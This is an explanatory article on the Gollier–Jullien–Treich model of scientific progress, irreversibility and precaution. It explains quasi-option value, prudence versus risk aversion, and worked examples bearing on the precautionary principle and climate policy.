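# The Gollier–Jullien–Treich model of scientific progress, irreversibility and precaution

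## Does the prospect of better science argue for acting now or for waiting?

The Gollier–Jullien–Treich model is an economic model of how strictly a society should limit a possibly harmful activity when it expects science to reveal more about the harm later. Three economists in Toulouse built it to examine the precautionary principle, a rule of environmental law, using the standard theory of rational choice under risk. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) compares two societies that face the same risk, to find which should limit the activity more now. In one, nobody expects to learn more about the risk, while in the other, research will provide some information before people have to choose again.

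Gollier, Jullien and Treich took their examples from the public health and environmental disputes of the time. Estimates of the damage carbon dioxide would do a century later differed by a factor of 20. Scientists were unsure whether "mad cow" disease could pass to people, as physicians in the mid-1980s had been unsure whether blood products could transmit AIDS. In cases like these, the harm depends on total exposure over time, and knowledge improves while the exposure continues.

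The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro. Under it, where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty" does not count "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that this is a fairly weak rule, because it only removes an excuse for inaction. At the Wingspread conference of 1998, some 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists went further, calling for precautionary measures outright and putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Gollier and colleagues misquote the Rio clause, with "and" in place of "or". This matters a little because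 the real wording also covers serious but reversible damage, which much of the 2000 paper deals with.

A regulator who wants to postpone a measure usually argues that scientific ignorance is temporary, so the decision should wait for studies that will be finished within, say, ten years. Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, observed that the precautionary principle reverses this order, since society acts first and revises the measure as it learns. Whether society should act first depends on the value of the coming knowledge and on what happens in the meantime. The model isolates these factors by comparing a society that expects to learn with one that does not. The comparison supports the principle if the society that expects to learn should make at least as much effort today as the other.

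Gollier and colleagues take their definition of "expecting to learn" from the statistician David Blackwell. Better information is a signal that spreads later beliefs more widely around the same starting beliefs. Suppose people think a substance has a 50 per cent chance of being harmful. A rough study will move their estimate to 60 or 40 per cent, with equal chances, while a thorough one will move it to 90 or 10. The average of the possible later estimates is 50 per cent in both cases, but the thorough study leaves people much better placed to choose. People who expect better information therefore have no reason to expect better news, and the substance is no safer. Gollier and colleagues compare economies that face the same risk and differ only in their experts.

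The comparison shows whether the prospect of learning should raise or lower today's precaution, but not how much precaution is right. Suppose the society without research should cut its use of a solvent by 80 per cent, and the society with research by 70. Expected learning then lowers the right amount of precaution, but both societies should still cut a great deal. With another solvent, learning might raise the right cut from 2 per cent to 5. Nobody can therefore tell from the direction alone whether an existing regulation is too strict or too lax.

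### Learn, then act

The case for waiting starts from the fact that people can direct their efforts better when they know more. Gollier (2001), in *Should we beware of the Precautionary Principle?*, pointed out that the principle contradicts the sound common-sense approach to risk of "looking before you leap".

The prospect of better science can justify delaying a measure that would otherwise be worth taking now. Suppose a factory's discharge has an even chance of being toxic. A filter costs 4, and it prevents harm worth 10 if the discharge is toxic and nothing if it is not. With no research in prospect, the town should fit the filter, because the expected benefit is 5, which leaves a net gain of 1. But if a laboratory will settle the question before any harm occurs, the town should wait and pay for the filter only if the discharge proves toxic, which raises its expected net gain to 3.

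Precaution can also be hard to undo. A power plant closed early stays closed, and money spent on abatement equipment cannot be recovered if the pollutant turns out to be mild. Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, weighed this irreversibility of investment against the irreversibility of environmental damage. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had written in 1995, in a passage that Gollier and colleagues quote, that rapid abatement may scrap capital unnecessarily, while delay may force faster and costlier scrapping later. Whether irreversibility favours caution therefore depends on which commitment is harder to reverse, and by how much.

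The filter example favours waiting by assuming that no harm occurs before the laboratory results arrive. If half the harm occurs before that, a filter fitted later can prevent only 5. The expected gain from waiting is then 0.5, less than the gain of 1 from fitting the filter at once, so the town should not wait.

### Act, then learn

Evidence of a danger may arrive too late to act on. By the time scientists had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, much of the damage could no longer be prevented. Treich's example is the ozone layer. The international community knew by 1974 that chlorine at very high altitude could destroy ozone molecules, but governments did not sign the Montreal Protocol, which began to reduce emissions of the responsible gases, until 1987. Treich concedes that a catastrophe looked improbable in 1974 and that the cost of cutting emissions would surely have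 far exceeded the expected benefit. The objection is that this calculation leaves out the irreversibility of the physical process, the cost of adjusting in a hurry, and the knowledge still to come. Such cases show what a proper calculation would have to include, but they cannot settle whether to act early or wait, because people remember the early warnings that proved right better than those that came to nothing.

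Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published such a calculation in a 1974 article on environmental preservation, and Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year. Fisher and Michael Hanemann restated the Arrow–Fisher model in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), using formulas simple enough to work through by hand. Their model has two periods, and a decision-maker who develops a piece of land in the first cannot restore it in the second. The decision-maker is risk-neutral, which means they care about the average gain but not the spread around it.

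Suppose developing a piece of land yields 1 now and either +3 or −4 later, with equal probability, while undeveloped land yields nothing. If no information will arrive, developing now has an expected value of 1 + ½(3) + ½(−4) = 0.5. Developing only in the second period has an expected value of −0.5, and the owner would know no more by then, so preserving the land now is worth 0 and the owner should develop it.

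If the owner will learn the true later yield before the second decision, developing now is still worth 0.5, because the owner can't undo it after learning the yield. An owner who preserves gives up the immediate 1, then develops if the news is good, gaining 3, and otherwise leaves the land alone. The value of preserving therefore rises to ½(3) + ½(0) = 1.5, which exceeds 0.5, so the owner should preserve.

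| | Develop now | Preserve now |
|---|---|---|
| No learning before the second decision | 0.5 | 0 |
| Learning before the second decision | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The right-hand column contains the quasi-option value, which is the extra value that expected learning gives to keeping a choice open. Here it is 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. Arrow and Fisher thought of it as a notional tax on development. An owner who ignores the coming information compares 0.5 with 0 and develops. A tax of 1.5 lowers the value of developing to −1, so the same owner correctly decides not to develop.

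Both learning and irreversibility are necessary for this result. Without learning, the owner develops, as the top row shows. If the owner could restore developed land free of charge, the best plan would be to develop now, collect the 1, and restore the land if the news is bad, for an expected payoff of 2.5. Treich makes the same point about investment in general, where the option value disappears if either element is missing. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* includes the practical point that delay gains nothing when research cannot reduce ignorance about a risk.

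Quasi-option value is easily confused with the net advantage of waiting. In the land example the quasi-option value is 1.5, but waiting beats immediate development by only 1.0 (1.5 against 0.5). Fisher and Hanemann wrote their note largely because the economist A. M. Freeman had mixed up the two. If the land's immediate yield were 3 instead of 1, developing now would be worth 2.5, while preserving, with learning, would still be worth 1.5. The quasi-option value would also still be 1.5. Learning would reduce the advantage of development from 2.5 to 1, which favours caution, but development would remain the right choice. Arrow and Fisher wrote in 1974 that an action being irreversible "does not mean that it should not be undertaken".

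Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes the quasi-option value of environmental economics from the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made standard in the study of investment. Treich's example belongs to the investment tradition. A project costs 500, returns 200 at once, and later returns either 1,000 or nothing, with equal chances and a discount rate of 10 per cent. Investing today has a net present value of about 155, so the project passes an ordinary cost–benefit test. Waiting to learn the later return and investing only if it is 1,000 is worth about 227. Treich calls the difference of roughly 73 the option value. Fisher and Hanemann's definition of quasi-option value would give 227, because an investor who waited and learned nothing would spend 500 to earn an expected 500, for no expected net gain.

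The argument depends on the information arriving whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and they think it fits most environmental disputes. Biologists, for example, can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without clearing the forest. Offshore oil is different because only exploratory drilling will show how much is there. When people can learn only by developing, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for at least some development.

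In laboratory experiments, people seem to follow the Arrow–Fisher–Henry logic when the problem is presented clearly. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, varied how much information subjects could expect before a later choice. They found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information take a less irreversible position today. Whether the logic applies to carbon dioxide or asbestos depends on the structure of those problems, which differs from that of the land problem.

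### When past exposure does harm of its own

The land result is unambiguous because today's choice affects the later period only by limiting what the owner can choose then. Later benefits depend on how much land is developed in the second period, regardless of when it was developed. If restoration were free, the limit would disappear and the first decision would not affect the second.

A society that has emitted a great deal of carbon dioxide must later cut its energy use further to reach any given concentration, and each cut lowers its welfare even if it can always cut more. This concerned Gollier and colleagues (2000) more than the possibility that a society would want to emit a negative quantity of the gas and be unable to, which they thought rather unlikely. Similarly, workers who have breathed asbestos fibres still carry the risk after the asbestos is removed. In both cases, past exposure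 lowers later welfare directly, in addition to any effect on the range of later choices. Earlier theory left out this direct effect, and Gollier and colleagues set out to include it. In *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich (2012) concluded that the familiar advice to keep options open under uncertainty has a "weak economic basis" once such other effects are included.

Arrow and Fisher did not need to consider attitudes to risk, but two such attitudes matter in this model, and they are easy to confuse.

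A risk-averse person prefers receiving a gamble's average outcome for certain to taking the gamble. For example, if a person's satisfaction equals the square root of their income, a sure 100 gives 10 units of satisfaction, while a coin toss for 200 or nothing gives about 7 on average. The person therefore prefers the sure sum. Economists measure this preference by absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, where v is utility as a function of consumption. This is how quickly the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as consumption grows.

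Prudence is the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier. Suppose someone's income next year changes from a certain 100 to an even chance of 50 or 150, which has the same average. If utility is logarithmic, an extra unit of income is worth 1/100 in the safe case and an average of 1/75 in the risky one (half of 1/50 plus half of 1/150), a third more. The person therefore saves more this year. The economist Miles Kimball introduced the measure of this tendency, absolute prudence, in 1990. It is P = −v‴/v″, where v is the utility function. A person can be risk-averse without being prudent. If the value of an extra unit falls linearly as income rises, the person dislikes the gamble but does not save more because of it.

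Prudence matters in comparing the two societies because the one that expects to learn will adjust its later behaviour more sharply, using the substance heavily after good news and sparingly after bad. Seen from today, its future is both more productive and more variable. The higher productivity is a reason to worry less now, but the greater variability gives a prudent society a reason to hold back. In the main cases that Gollier and colleagues could solve, the prospect of learning leads society to use less now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. This result does not yet include any limit on what people can later undo.

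## The model and its condition on prudence

Gollier and colleagues reduced the problem to one product and two periods. Society uses an amount c₁ of the product now and c₂ later. A share δ of the early use is still toxic in the second period, so the stock that does harm is δc₁ + c₂, and each unit of this stock costs society x units of later consumption. Nobody knows x at the start. Before choosing c₂, society sees a signal y, such as the result of a study, and revises its estimate of x. It therefore chooses c₁ to maximise

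u(c₁) + E over signals y of { max over c₂ of E[ v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)) given y ] }

where u and v are the utility functions for the two periods and E stands for the expected value, the average weighted by probability.

Suppose society uses 10 units now, half of which stay toxic, and 5 units later. The harmful stock is then 10. If x turns out to be 0.2, the harm is 2, and the product adds a net 3 to second-period consumption. If x is 1.5, the harm is 15, and the product reduces second-period consumption by 10.

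To simplify the algebra, let C be the harmful stock and z = 1 − x the net gain from one more unit of later use. Second-period utility then becomes v(zC − δc₁). An investor deciding how much to put into a risky asset faces the same problem, with C as the amount invested and z as the return. Each unit of early use lowers the investor's starting wealth by δ.

The model rests on several assumptions. Society maximises expected utility and revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, so it treats a probability the same way whether the evidence behind it is weak or strong. Harm is proportional to the stock, which rules out thresholds beyond which damage suddenly accelerates. Harm also consists of lost consumption, which excludes losses that no amount of consumption could make good. The signal is equally informative however much of the product people use, so learning is independent in Fisher and Hanemann's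 sense. A single decision-maker bears all the costs and benefits, so there are no lobbies and no other countries to bargain with. For now, decisions are also fully reversible, because c₂ may be negative, which means that society removes some of the stock.

### Epstein's test

One more unit of early use brings a benefit of u′(c₁) now, but keeping the later stock unchanged requires δ fewer units of later use, whatever x turns out to be. Society should therefore use the product up to the point where u′(c₁) equals δ times the expected marginal utility of later consumption. If the prospect of learning raises that expected marginal utility, society should reduce early use.

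The economist Larry Epstein published a general test for this in 1980, which Gollier and colleagues restate as their Lemma 1. Let p be society's beliefs about x after the signal, and let M(p) be the expected marginal utility of later consumption once society has chosen the best c₂ for those beliefs. Better information always lowers c₁ if and only if M is a convex function of p. It always raises c₁ if M is concave. A convex function curves upwards, so its average over two points is higher than its value halfway between them. Better information spreads beliefs around the same average, so it raises the average of M when M is convex.

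The test is exact but hard to use, because beliefs affect M in two ways. They set the weight on each possible level of harm, and they determine how much of the product society later uses. Even an ordinary-looking utility function can give an M that is neither convex nor concave.

### Why prudence must be twice risk aversion

Small risks make the calculation tractable. Gollier and colleagues use Paul Samuelson's sense of "small": the spread of z is slight and its average is slighter still, so that only the average and the variance matter. Let v′, A and P be marginal utility, absolute risk aversion and absolute prudence at the level of consumption society would have with no harmful stock at all (C = 0). The best stock is then approximately

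C ≈ (1/A) · Ez / E(z²)

A more risk-averse society accepts a smaller stock, and any society accepts a larger one when the average net gain is large relative to the spread. Putting this C into a second-order expansion of marginal utility gives

M ≈ v′ · [1 + (P/2A − 1) · (Ez)² / E(z²)]

The ratio R = (Ez)²/E(z²) measures how clearly the evidence favors or counts against the product. It is zero when expected gain and expected harm balance.

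The −1 in the formula is the wealth effect. By adjusting its use to the evidence, society gains R/A in average consumption, which lowers the value of a further unit by a proportion A × R/A = R. The term P/2A is the precautionary effect. The same adjustment makes later consumption vary, with a mean square of R/A², and this variation raises the value of a further unit by a proportion (P/2A) × R if society is prudent. The 2 appears because the expansion halves the mean-square term but not the change in the average.

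R is convex in beliefs, so better information always raises its average. Whether M also rises depends on the sign of P/(2A) − 1. Learning therefore lowers early use exactly when P > 2A, and has no effect when P = 2A.

For example, suppose z is either +0.1 or −0.1, and society thinks the good outcome has a probability of 60 per cent. R is then 0.04. If a study will move the probability to 50 or 70 per cent, with equal chances, R will be either 0 or 0.16, with an average of 0.08. The table shows the expected marginal utility of later consumption, relative to v′, for three power utility functions.

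| Relative risk aversion γ | P/2A | M/v′ without the study | Average M/v′ with the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With γ = 0.5, the study makes early use more harmful, so society should use less while it waits for the results. With γ = 2, the same study makes early use slightly less harmful. Both societies are risk-averse and prudent, but prudence outweighs the wealth effect only when γ = 0.5.

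The condition P ≥ 2A is demanding. Economists commonly accept that people become more willing to take a given gamble as they grow richer, but this amounts only to P ≥ A. Gollier and colleagues offer one argument that the stronger condition is natural, based on a 1982 proposal by Gerard Debreu and Tjalling Koopmans to measure risk aversion by −v″/(v′)² instead of −v″/v′. If people's risk aversion falls with wealth on that measure, P ≥ 2A follows. But the argument then depends on which measure should fall with wealth, and most economists state the property in terms of A.

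### How far the condition reaches

The small-risk result is Gollier and colleagues' Proposition 3. Their other propositions cover larger risks.

| Proposition | Utility function | Kind of risk | When better information lowers early use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HARA | Any | When 0 < γ < 1 |
| 2 | Not HARA | Any | No rule holds for every risk |
| 3 | Any | Small | When P ≥ 2A |
| 4 | Any | Two possible levels of harm | When P ≥ 2A |

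HARA utility is the family in which 1/A is linear in consumption. Gollier and colleagues write it as v(c) = [γ/(1−γ)]·(η + c/γ)^(1−γ), where η is a constant. For every member of the family, P = A(γ+1)/γ, so P exceeds 2A exactly when γ lies between 0 and 1. For power utility, γ is relative risk aversion, A = γ/c and P = (γ+1)/c, so the condition P ≥ 2A reduces to γ ≤ 1. Exponential utility, the limit as γ goes to infinity, has P = A, so learning leads society to use more now.

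Proposition 1 holds for large risks because the HARA form separates early use from beliefs. The best later stock is always proportional to η − δc₁/γ, so the value of the second period is γ/(1−γ) times the product of a factor containing only c₁ and a factor g(p) containing only beliefs. This value must be convex in beliefs because a lone decision-maker can always ignore information. M is proportional to g, so both are convex when γ is between 0 and 1, which makes γ/(1−γ) positive, and concave when γ is above 1, which makes it negative.

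With logarithmic utility, the value of the second period is a sum rather than a product of two terms, one that depends on c₁ and one that depends on beliefs. Changing the quality of the information changes only the second term, so learning still makes society better off but doesn't change c₁, the best level of consumption today.

In the early 1990s, William Nordhaus, and Alan Manne and Richard Richels, built models of the economy and the climate and found that the prospect of learning hardly changed the best policy. Others used these findings to support modest cuts in carbon dioxide over the following decade. Gollier and colleagues suggest that the models' assumptions may explain the result. Many such models assumed logarithmic utility and placed no limit on reversing past emissions, and in the two-period model those assumptions together make learning irrelevant. If this is the explanation,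 the result comes from a convenient choice of utility function and is not evidence about the climate. Gollier and colleagues add in a footnote that the idea would have to be checked in a model closer to Nordhaus's, which has many periods and a different account of damage.

Outside the HARA family, P ≥ 2A is not enough on its own. Proposition 2 implies that for any other utility function, there is some risk and some pair of studies for which the more informative study makes it optimal to use less now, and another risk and pair for which it makes it optimal to use more. This is true even if prudence is more than twice risk aversion at every level of consumption. The condition is sufficient only if the risk is also small, or if the harm can take just two values. A regulator who thinks a chemical is either harmless or dangerous to a known degree can rely on Proposition 4. If the harm could be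 nil, moderate or severe, that proposition no longer applies, and the regulator would need to know much more about the probabilities. Gollier and colleagues had expected to find a more general rule, but they conclude that society's attitude to risk cannot justify the precautionary principle by itself, whatever the risk.

Later work generalized this. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, found the necessary and sufficient condition for a class of problems in which someone decides, learns and decides again. They also proved that the effect of information is ambiguous in general and listed all the specifications for which it is not. De Lara (2018), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, approached the same question geometrically, by comparing the sets of outcomes that remain available after a high and a low first decision. The comparison gives a clear answer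 if the higher decision's set equals the lower decision's set with a fixed collection of outcomes added to it.

Applied to the Gollier–Jullien–Treich model, De Lara's condition requires that stretching and shifting consumption multiply marginal utility by a constant M: v′(αc + β) = M·v′(c) for every c. The HARA functions have this property. De Lara concludes that the preferences for which learning always encourages caution form "a restricted class". His result explains why learning has a definite effect on early use under HARA utility, but the direction of that effect depends on γ. Power utility satisfies the condition with both γ = 0.5 and γ = 2, and Proposition 1 shows that learning raises early use when γ = 2.

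### Is relative risk aversion below 1?

Gollier and colleagues noted that econometric estimates of γ ranged from 0.1 to 100, which made the evidence at the time nearly useless for this purpose. Risk aversion alone could explain why shares have historically earned so much more than safe bonds only if γ were about 30. At that value, the prospect of learning would clearly favour using more now.

More recent evidence has narrowed the range considerably. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies of how households and investors spread consumption over time. They found that researchers tend to report large estimates and leave small ones unpublished. After correcting for this, they put the mean at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. Their working paper, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), gives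 uncorrected means of 7.5 in economics and 45 in finance. Modellers most often assume a value of 10.

A mean of 1 would put society on the borderline, but it does not show that learning is irrelevant. In the Gollier–Jullien–Treich model, γ measures both dislike of risk and reluctance to let consumption vary between periods. Elminejad and colleagues used only studies that separate the two, and they warn that their result does not support logarithmic utility, because other evidence suggests that the reluctance to vary consumption is about 3.

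Whether learning favours more or less use now depends on θ, society's reluctance to shift consumption over time. Suppose society values the uncertain later period by the sure level of consumption it would accept in exchange. With power utility, that level equals baseline consumption multiplied by a factor G, which better information raises. An extra unit of baseline consumption then adds G to the sure level, but each unit added is worth less because society is better off. The net value of the extra unit is proportional to G^(1−θ), which falls as G rises whenever θ is above 1. A θ of 3 would therefore mean that learning favours more use now, even if risk aversion were 1 or less.

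Since the model concerns a decision by society, the relevant number may be the elasticity of marginal utility, which governments use to compare the consumption of richer and poorer generations. Under expected utility, this elasticity is the same γ. If γ is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to a person with twice the consumption. At 1.5 it is worth about 35 per cent as much, and at 0.5 about 71 per cent. A γ well below 1 therefore implies that a pound loses rather little of its value as people grow richer.

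Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, estimated the parameter from income tax schedules, saving, consumer demand and insurance. Their central estimate was 1.5, and the confidence interval excluded 1. Private insurance decisions are a poor guide to how society should treat its future members, but taxes are at least a collective choice, and the estimate from taxes alone was also about 1.5.

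Economists' recommendations are somewhat lower. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting Disentangled*, surveyed experts on the long-term discount rate, who gave a mean of 1.35 and a median of 1. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, ran a new survey for an independent review commissioned by the UK Treasury. The median was 1 among all respondents and 1.4 among the experts. They recommended raising the British government's value from 1 to 1.25, and their summary report put the likely range at 1 to 1.5. One respondent thought 0.8 more accurate than 1, and some estimates based on foreign aid decisions also fall below 1. According to Freeman and Groom, the value in Nordhaus's climate model had risen to 1.5 by the 2023 version, so logarithmic utility could not explain a negligible effect of learning there.

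Most of this evidence puts γ at 1 or moderately above it, where the precautionary effect is too weak by itself to justify using less of the product now. If γ exceeds 1 and everything can be undone, a society that expects to learn should use somewhat more of the product now than one that does not. Both may still need to restrict it severely, and the difference between them may be slight when γ is close to 1. In the example from the study above, with γ at 1.25, the prospect of learning lowers the expected marginal utility of later consumption by only about 0.4 per cent.

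## What irreversibility adds, and what else can justify precaution

In the model so far, society can remove the product from the environment once research shows that it is harmful. But nobody can remove asbestos fibres from the lungs, and removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere would be very expensive. Gollier and colleagues therefore add the constraint c₂ ≥ 0, which means that society can stop using the product after bad news but cannot remove what remains from early use. The toxic stock can then fall no faster than it decays.

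Removing the δ units that remain from one unit of early use costs society δ units of later consumption, whatever x turns out to be. If the constraint prevents removal, they do harm worth δx. Society would want to remove them only if it expected x to be above about 1, so the constraint raises the cost of early use after bad news and makes no difference after good news. Better research makes seriously bad news more likely, which raises the average cost of early use. This is the irreversibility effect, as in the land example.

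### Proposition 5

Gollier and colleagues' Proposition 5 shows that when nobody can remove the stock, learning favours caution under the same conditions that were sufficient in the reversible case: P ≥ 2A and at least one of HARA utility, a small risk or only two possible levels of harm. Under these conditions, the irreversibility effect and the precautionary effect both favour using less now.

The proof relies on Epstein's test, under which learning lowers early use if the expected later loss from that use is a convex function of beliefs. Where the constraint does not bind, this loss is proportional to M, the expected marginal utility from the reversible model, which is convex under the stated conditions. Where it does bind, c₂ stays at zero whatever people believe, so the loss is linear in beliefs and therefore convex. Gollier and colleagues show that if P ≥ 2A, the loss that applies is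 always the larger of the two. The larger of two convex functions is convex, so learning lowers early use.

If P is less than 2A, the wealth effect outweighs the precautionary effect, but irreversibility acts in the opposite direction, so the net result depends on the size of each effect.

### A worked example

Gollier and colleagues illustrate this with the utility function u(c) = v(c) = (100 + c)^(1−γ)/(1−γ). Nine-tenths of early use remains toxic (δ = 0.9), and the harm per unit, x, is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.15. A study then changes the probability that the harm is low to either ½ + θ or ½ − θ. With θ = 0, the study provides no information. With θ = 0.2, the probability becomes 70 or 30 per cent, and the expected harm per unit becomes 0.905 or 1.045, respectively.

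Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) gives the simplest calculation. In the reversible case, society should choose c₁ so that

1/(100 + c₁) = 0.9/(100 − 0.9c₁)

which gives c₁ = 5.6 for any θ. If society cannot remove the stock and θ = 0.2, the constraint binds after bad news, and the condition becomes

1/(100 + c₁) = 0.45/(100 − 0.9c₁) + 0.45 × [0.24/(100 − 0.72c₁) + 0.805/(100 − 1.035c₁)]

The first term on the right is the cost after good news, and the second is the cost after bad news. The solution is c₁ = 4.3. The table gives the best early use for this value of γ and others. Gollier and colleagues plotted results for 0.5, 1 and 2, and the row for 1.5 uses the same equations with Groom and Maddison's central estimate for the UK.

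| γ | No learning (θ = 0) | Learning, reversible (θ = 0.2) | Learning, irreversible (θ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 1.5 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

For γ = 0.5 in the reversible case, Gollier and colleagues give a value of about 4 in their text, but their stated parameters produce this value at θ = 0.175, not 0.2.

With γ = 0.5, learning lowers early use even if society can remove the stock, and irreversibility lowers it further. With γ = 1, the whole reduction comes from irreversibility. With γ = 2, learning still raises early use slightly, from 2.9 to 3.1. Along the way, early use dips by a few hundredths when the constraint first binds, at a θ of about 0.07, and later rises again.

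The row for γ = 1.5 matters most in practice, since most of the evidence puts γ at 1 or moderately above it. In that row, the irreversibility effect just outweighs the wealth effect, so learning lowers early use from 3.8 to 3.7. Irreversibility can therefore justify more caution even when a society's attitude to risk alone would not. But the margin is very small in this example, and a different δ or range of harm could reverse the result.

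This row also bears on a dispute over whether the condition P ≥ 2A is necessary. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) objected that Gollier and colleagues had called the condition necessary when it was only sufficient. Learning may lower early use in a particular problem even though the condition fails, as it does here with γ = 1.5. Gollier and colleagues were looking for a condition that would hold for every study and every first-period utility function, and in that sense it is necessary in the reversible model. A regulator considering one substance needs only the weaker result. A later version, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2005), found that the irreversibility effect fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. With power utility this means a high γ, which agrees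 with the last row of the table.

The reversible column allows society to remove more than the stock that remains. With γ = 1, about 5 units of early use remain in the second period, but after bad news society would choose to remove about 147. The stock would then be negative, and society would gain if the product proved toxic, as a short seller gains when a share price falls. If society could remove all of the remaining stock but no more, early use with θ = 0.2 would be 3.9, 5.6, 4.6 and 3.8 for the four values of γ. Measured against this case, being unable to clean up lowers early use by 2.2 units for γ = 0.5, compared with 0.6 in the table.

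### When prevention is hard to undo

The constraint c₂ ≥ 0 covers only irreversible damage. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, compared this with the irreversibility of investment in pollution control. In Kolstad's model, society cannot control emissions less in the second period than in the first. The prospect of learning then gives it a reason to invest less now, so that it will regret less if the news is good.

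Gollier and colleagues accept this result and say that a limit such as c₂ ≤ kc₁ would probably reverse their own. Their example shows how strong the reversal can be. Suppose γ is 1, society can remove the stock freely, and later use cannot exceed 20 times early use, because an economy that has adapted to doing without the product takes time to change back. Without learning, society would choose 5.6 units now and about 74 later, so the limit has no effect. With θ = 0.2, society would want almost 300 units after good news, but the limit would prevent this, so the best early use rises to about 12.3. If society also cannot remove the stock, the best early use is still about 12.1.

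The figure of 20 is arbitrary, and a looser limit would matter less. For climate policy, Ha-Duong used figures from a model of the economy and the climate to show that environmental irreversibility outweighed investment irreversibility in most cases. The option value of a precautionary policy was about half its opportunity cost. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, found that large uncertainty favours cutting emissions at once, but that when uncertainty is small, the two irreversibilities have opposing effects and there is no simple rule.

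### Why learning can favour higher emissions

A different objection applies even if prevention can be undone at no cost. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming fails both of Epstein's sufficient conditions for the irreversibility effect. Economists therefore could not use Epstein's analysis to conclude that the prospect of learning justifies deeper cuts now, and in some cases that prospect justifies higher emissions.

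This is because society can adapt its later emissions to what it learns. Suppose 2 units of early emissions remain in the atmosphere. If society later emits e units, the marginal benefit is 10 − e and the marginal damage is x times the total stock, 2 + e. The severity x is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Society emits until marginal benefit equals expected marginal damage.

| | Later emissions | Stock | Marginal damage |
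|---|---|---|---|
| No learning (average x = 1) | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Learns that x = 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Learns that x = 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

The average marginal damage is 5.6 with learning and 6 without it. Society emits less when the damage is severe, so a unit left over from the first period does less harm in the case where it would have been most dangerous. Early emissions therefore do less harm on average, and society should emit slightly more now. Society never wants to remove carbon dioxide in this example, so a ban on removal changes nothing. The ban would matter only if x could exceed 5.

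Gollier and colleagues respond that, in their model, the constraint on removal by itself always favours caution. Any reversal comes from the accumulated stock's direct effect on later welfare, which is present whether or not the constraint binds. Proposition 5 gives conditions under which the effects together favour caution, but it assumes that each unit of stock does the same harm. In the warming example, each additional unit does more harm than the last, so the proposition does not apply and Ulph and Ulph's result stands.

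Times Higher Education reported this research as a finding that cutting carbon dioxide emissions would be economically damaging. That confuses whether learning calls for more or less precaution with how much precaution is right. In the example above, learning lowers the marginal damage of early emissions by only about 7 per cent, so deep cuts could still be right.

### Aversion to ambiguity

Every argument so far treats well-founded and poorly founded probabilities alike, which many economists consider the standard theory's greatest weakness in dealing with scientific uncertainty. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*, argue that what is unknown about the climate is hard to express as probabilities, which limits the value of expected utility theory. Gollier and Treich (2008), in *Precautionary principle*, list ambiguity aversion, the preference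 for known probabilities over unknown ones, as a third possible basis for the principle, alongside the irreversibility and precautionary effects.

Suppose a chemical may cause damage worth 100, and banning it costs 7. If long experience shows that the probability of damage is 5 per cent, the expected damage is 5, and a risk-neutral society should allow the chemical. Now suppose there is no such experience, and two equally credible models give probabilities of 1 per cent and 9 per cent. Under expected utility theory, society averages them to 5 per cent and still allows the chemical. A society that is extremely averse to ambiguity uses the worse model, expects damage of 9, and bans the chemical. A less averse society gives the worse model more than half the weight, and bans the chemical if that weight exceeds three-quarters.

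This argument is about how much precaution is right, and it would apply even if nobody expected to learn anything, so it does not show that the prospect of learning should raise precaution. Research that will soon settle which model is correct may strengthen the case for waiting.

Claude Henry and Marc Henry gave the argument a formal basis in 2002. According to Godard's *On the Precautionary Principle* (2026), they showed that a society would do worse if it ignored ambiguous risks when making decisions. In *Discussion of "Formalization and Applications of the Precautionary Principle"* (2026), Tallon emphasises that they defined scientific knowledge independently of anyone's preferences. This separates the question of what the evidence shows from how cautious society wants to be.

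Godard also warns that this kind of reasoning can make a hazard look more serious the earlier people consider it. When scientists know little, they can rule out few bad outcomes, so a society that plans for the worst credible case will impose its strictest measures on the risks it understands least. It may then give less attention to a well-studied danger than to a speculative one.

Lange and Treich (2008) point out in *Uncertainty, learning and ambiguity in economic models on climate policy* that ambiguity aversion is also difficult to use when decisions follow one another. For example, an ambiguity-averse person may plan what to do after each possible research result, then no longer want to follow the plan once the result is known.

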